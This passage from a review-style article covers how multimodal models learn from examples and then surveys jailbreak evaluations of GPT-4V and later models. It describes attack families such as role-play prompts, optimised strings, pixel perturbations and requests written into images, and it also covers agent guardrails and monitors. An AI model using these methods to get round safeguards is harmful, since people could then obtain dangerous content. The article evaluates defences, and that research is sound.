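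Like Chen, Wang and Li think pictures and text are poorly connected inside the model, but they place the failure later. In their account, the query begins to draw on the demonstrations only in the late layers, where the model no longer represents the rule reliably, so the answer depends mostly on what stands out in the query image. If they are right, DARA's extra attention to images may not be enough, because DARA acts in the first layer, long before the rule has to reach the query. Wang and Li's own remedy, which reuses the middle layers' attention pattern in the later layers, raised scores by at most about 1.1 points, so the evidence for their account is still limited.

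Part of the gap may have nothing to do with learning from examples. In *TwinICL*, Xue, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave four open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families the same 38 tasks as lists of shape names and as pictures of the shapes. With 16 examples, accuracy was 12 to 29 points lower on the pictures. On five of the tasks, the team also tested models by stating the rule instead of giving examples. GPT-5.4 then scored 100% on text and 81% on pictures, and Qwen3.5-35B scored 97.6% on text and 45.4% on pictures.

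Xue and colleagues gave models 16 examples without stating the rule. GPT-5.4's score on the pictures rose from 59% to 99% when they told it to look for a shared rule and turned on its reasoning mode. With the same help, Qwen3.5-35B reached only 62%. Adding captions that named the shapes raised its score to 97%, so much of its remaining difficulty was in reading the pictures, even though they showed only plain shapes in a fixed layout.

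## Testing GPT-4V and later systems against jailbreaks

A model that accepts images can be attacked in more ways than one that accepts only text. People seeking harmful answers can try to get them by manipulating an image that accompanies the request or by putting the request itself into the image. By early 2024 researchers had published many text jailbreaks and several image jailbreaks, but they had used different questions and counted successes differently, and there was little evidence about commercial models. In *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) used a common set of questions to test 32 existing attacks on models that included two of OpenAI's.

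### Questions, attacks and models

The test set has 1,445 harmful questions, which the team collected from published benchmarks, a dataset of toxic chat messages and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. The questions are spread unevenly across 11 policies on what a model should not help with. Criminal planning has 613 questions, violence and hate 254, and sexual content 242, which together make up 77% of the set. Misinformation has nine and privacy violations eight.

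The paper gives only overall failure rates, so a model could do badly on privacy without any visible effect on its score. One more bad answer would raise the failure rate on privacy by 12.5 percentage points but hardly change the overall rate. Another 150 questions ask for health, financial or legal advice, and a sensible general answer to some of these would do little harm.

Of the 32 attacks, 29 change the text and three use the image. People wrote 27 of the text attacks, using devices such as role-play and unusual formats. The other two use programs to search for effective wording; one program produces nonsensical strings and the other produces readable text. One image attack displays the request as text in the picture. The other two make computed changes to the pixels, much like the manipulated images in *Stop Reasoning!*, but aim for a harmful answer instead of a wrong one.

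The paper tests 11 models, five text-only and six multimodal. All are open except GPT-4, tested with the text attacks, and GPT-4V, tested with the image attacks. The main text swaps the version names of these two, but the appendix correctly gives gpt-4-1106-preview as the text-only model and gpt-4-vision-preview as the one that accepts images.

### Two judges

Chen and colleagues calculated each attack success rate using two methods. The first method checks the reply for about a hundred phrases typical of refusals, such as "I cannot" and "I apologize", and counts the attack as successful if none appear. The second uses Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that labels the reply safe or unsafe.

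The phrase list and Llama Guard give very different results even when the model receives the harmful question without an attack. GPT-4 fails on 26.11% of the questions (about 380) according to the phrase list, but on 0.68% (about ten) according to Llama Guard. For Fuyu, a small open multimodal model, the figures are 99.93% and 8.66%.

The two measures differ because the phrase list checks wording, while Llama Guard is meant to detect harm. The phrase list counts a reply as a successful jailbreak even if the model declines in words that are not on the list, gives safety advice, misunderstands the question or produces nonsense. Fuyu almost never used a refusal phrase, yet Llama Guard flagged only about one in twelve of its replies as harmful. Most of the others were probably irrelevant or too poor to be useful.

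The phrase list can also miss harmful replies. Under one hand-written attack on Llama 2, Llama Guard classified 26.72% of the replies as harmful, but only 19.90% lacked a refusal phrase. At least 6.8% of the replies therefore contained a refusal phrase and were still classified as harmful. This can happen when a model apologises and then complies, or when a helpful answer includes one of the list's ordinary phrases, such as "I don't" or "I must".

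The choice of judge changes which model looks safer. MiniGPT-4 scores worse than LLaVA-1.5 when the phrase list is the judge (87.12% against 73.96%) but better when Llama Guard is (9.68% against 17.93%).

Llama Guard is the better measure, and the paper's main results rely on it, but it can also make mistakes. Some of the hand-written attacks lead to replies in odd formats, which a classifier may misread. Under two of these attacks, more than 97% of GPT-4's replies contained no refusal phrase, yet Llama Guard flagged none of the replies. They may have been harmless, or the classifier may have failed to recognise the harm. The paper reports no human ratings, which could settle the question.

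### Results for images

The table shows the percentage of replies that Llama Guard judged harmful in the paper's main comparison.

| Model | No attack | Pixel changes, method 1 | Pixel changes, method 2 | Writing in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.68 | 34.08 | 36.74 | 35.99 |
| Fuyu | 8.66 | 6.75 | 6.27 | 34.90 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17.93 | 15.75 | 17.11 | 25.90 |
| CogVLM | 6.95 | 9.68 | 8.38 | 16.36 |
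| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.39 | 2.45 | 2.86 | 14.52 |
| GPT-4V | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

GPT-4V's worst result, 0.07%, amounts to about one question. When measured with the phrase list, GPT-4V's rate was 9.11% without an attack, and none of the three attacks raised it, which also suggests they didn't weaken the model.

The team prepared both pixel attacks on MiniGPT-4, so that model's figures for them are a special case. The attacks had little effect when transferred to the other models. The largest increase was under three points, on CogVLM, and the rates for LLaVA-1.5 and Fuyu fell. Displaying the request as writing worked much better, raising the rate on every open model by 8 to 26 points.

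### Results for text

The next table gives the highest rate that any text attack of each kind reached, again in percent and according to Llama Guard.

| Model | No attack | Hand-written | Optimised, unreadable | Optimised, readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco | 32.72 | 72.53 | 33.67 | 46.90 |
| Vicuna | 10.97 | 64.83 | 37.36 | 57.06 |
| ChatGLM2 | 8.93 | 46.01 | 24.47 | 37.83 |
| Llama 2 | 0.07 | 26.72 | 0.61 | 11.04 |
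| GPT-4 | 0.68 | 5.06 | 2.39 | 0.07 |

GPT-4 was generally the most resistant, although Llama 2 did better with no attack and against the unreadable strings. GPT-4's 5.06% rate probably comes from a smaller sample than the other models' results. All of its rates for hand-written attacks correspond to whole numbers of replies out of 435, so the team seems to have used only 435 questions to test it against those attacks, which the paper does not mention. If so, 5.06% means 22 harmful replies.

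The attack that worked best on GPT-4 succeeded at most 0.75% of the time on any of the open models, and the one that worked best on Llama 2 never succeeded on GPT-4. The paper does not discuss this difference. A likely reason is that the small models could not follow the more complicated prompts well enough to give a harmful answer. If so, tests on small models will miss some of the attacks that matter most for more capable models.

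### Why GPT-4V resisted

Chen and colleagues argue that GPT-4V resists the pixel attacks because they leave the harmful question in plain text, so the model, or a filter in front of it, can recognise the question and refuse it regardless of the picture. This does not explain why GPT-4V also refused when the harmful request was written in the picture and the accompanying text was harmless. The paper reports that result without explaining it.

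They think GPT-4 resisted the readable optimised prompts because these start from well-known jailbreaks, which OpenAI may already have trained it to reject. OpenAI does not give outsiders access to either model's internals, so these explanations remain plausible guesses.

The team cites safety training to explain the open models' results. Llama 2 and the language model inside Qwen-VL-Chat had it, but Vicuna, which MiniGPT-4 uses, did not. One exception is CogVLM, which also uses Vicuna, yet attacks written in the picture succeeded almost as rarely on it as on Qwen-VL-Chat.

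### Limits of the test

The optimised attacks need access to a model's parameters, so the team prepared them on small open models with about 7 billion parameters and then transferred them to GPT-4V. The near-zero success rates on GPT-4V show that these attacks did not carry over, but they are weak evidence about an attacker who adapts to the model's replies. A less restricted version of one of the pixel attacks reached 52.35% on MiniGPT-4, which gives an idea of how much direct access can matter.

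The rates also describe one attack at a time, while a real attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 5%, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 64% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that refuses a question once is more likely to refuse it again, but a model that a single attack breaks 5% of the time is still less safe than that rate suggests.

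Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V was no more vulnerable to image attacks than to text attacks. But they compared only three image methods with 29 text methods, and used a different 2023 version of GPT-4 for each group. All 32 attacks came from earlier research, so developers have had years to train newer models against them.

### Reasoning models and research agents

Many newer models reason before they answer, and some work as agents that carry out long tasks. Chen led a paper on the safety of each kind in October 2025, and both papers have since been revised and retitled. *Strong but Brittle* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that safeguards which rely on a model's own reasoning about safety can fail in open models, and concluded that these safeguards are necessary but need stronger safety training in the underlying model. Research agents can answer requests that the underlying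 model refuses, which *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces partly to the way agents divide the work into steps.

A single check at the start can miss harm that builds up while an agent plans, searches and writes. On their project page, Chen and colleagues recommend checks at four points:

1. Before planning, the system should refuse harmful requests.
2. Once there is a plan, it should validate the plan and replace it if it looks suspicious.
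3. During the search, it should filter the material it retrieves.
4. Before releasing the final report, it should review the whole text.

The revised paper tests a related safeguard, a monitor that examines the language model's internal state at each stage and stops the work after repeated warnings. On 313 harmful prompts, the monitor cut the attack success rate from 42% to 5%, as judged by another language model. On a second set of 100 prompts, the rate fell from 35% to 4%. The starting rates match those the paper gives for plain harmful requests, so the test apparently did not include jailbreaks, and the monitor might do worse against them.

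A safeguard that stops the work so readily may also block harmless research. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave finding the right balance to future work. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), which presents another system with checks at several stages, notes the same risk and adds that such a system may miss new kinds of harm.

Agents also make the choice of judge more important, because a long report can avoid every refusal phrase and still be useless to an attacker. For the revised paper, human experts rated the agent's reports on the 313 prompts. Their ratings correlated at only 0.16 with a measure of whether the agent refused, but at 0.65 with the team's own automatic score, which also reflects how far a report serves the harmful purpose. The automatic score still differs from the experts' ratings on many individual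 reports.

### Jailbreak resistance in 2026

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five multimodal models with established jailbreaks in January 2026. It scores safety on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| Model | Score under text attacks | Score under attacks with images and text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54.26 | 97.24 |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.42 | 78.89 |
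| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.17 | 75.44 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 46.39 | 68.34 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 31.43 | 58.68 |

Every model did better against attacks with images than against text attacks. This fits Chen's finding that images were not GPT-4V's weak point, but the two columns use different sets of attacks, which may not be equally strong. The differences between models are more informative. On attacks with images, GPT-5.2 scored nearly 40 points higher than Doubao 1.8, so resistance to visual jailbreaks was still not standard at the start of 2026.

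Ma and colleagues conclude that all the models became substantially less safe under attack. Their figures support this for text. With images, however, GPT-5.2 scored 92.14 on ordinary safety benchmarks and 97.24 under attack, and Grok's two scores were almost equal. The attacks are very unlikely to have made GPT-5.2 safer, so the benchmarks probably contain harder questions than the attack test.

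The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports OpenAI's own tests of three newer models on disallowed requests that combine text and images, in the categories of hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content. Between 96.6% and 99.9% of the replies were not unsafe, depending on the category and the model. GPT-4V had a perfect score from Llama Guard when Chen's team asked it harmful questions without an attack. The difference does not show that safety has declined, because OpenAI used other questions and graders and switched off the safeguards that surround the model in its products.

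According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, generally did better on the same image tests than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of those three models. It was also more resistant to jailbreaks. In a set of OpenAI tests on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some comparisons of this kind favour the newer model. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreaks from prompts that other AI models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were bound to do badly. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used in training, to test whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks. Astra still refused at high rates.

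Astra also resisted attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation better than earlier models did. The model succeeds in this test only if it withstands every attempt the attacker may make, so the test accounts for persistent attackers, unlike Chen's single-attack rates. However, OpenAI doesn't mention images when describing its jailbreak tests, so they provide little evidence about visual jailbreaks.

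A newer model is not necessarily safer on every measure. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. Its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 had mixed results, and the model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.
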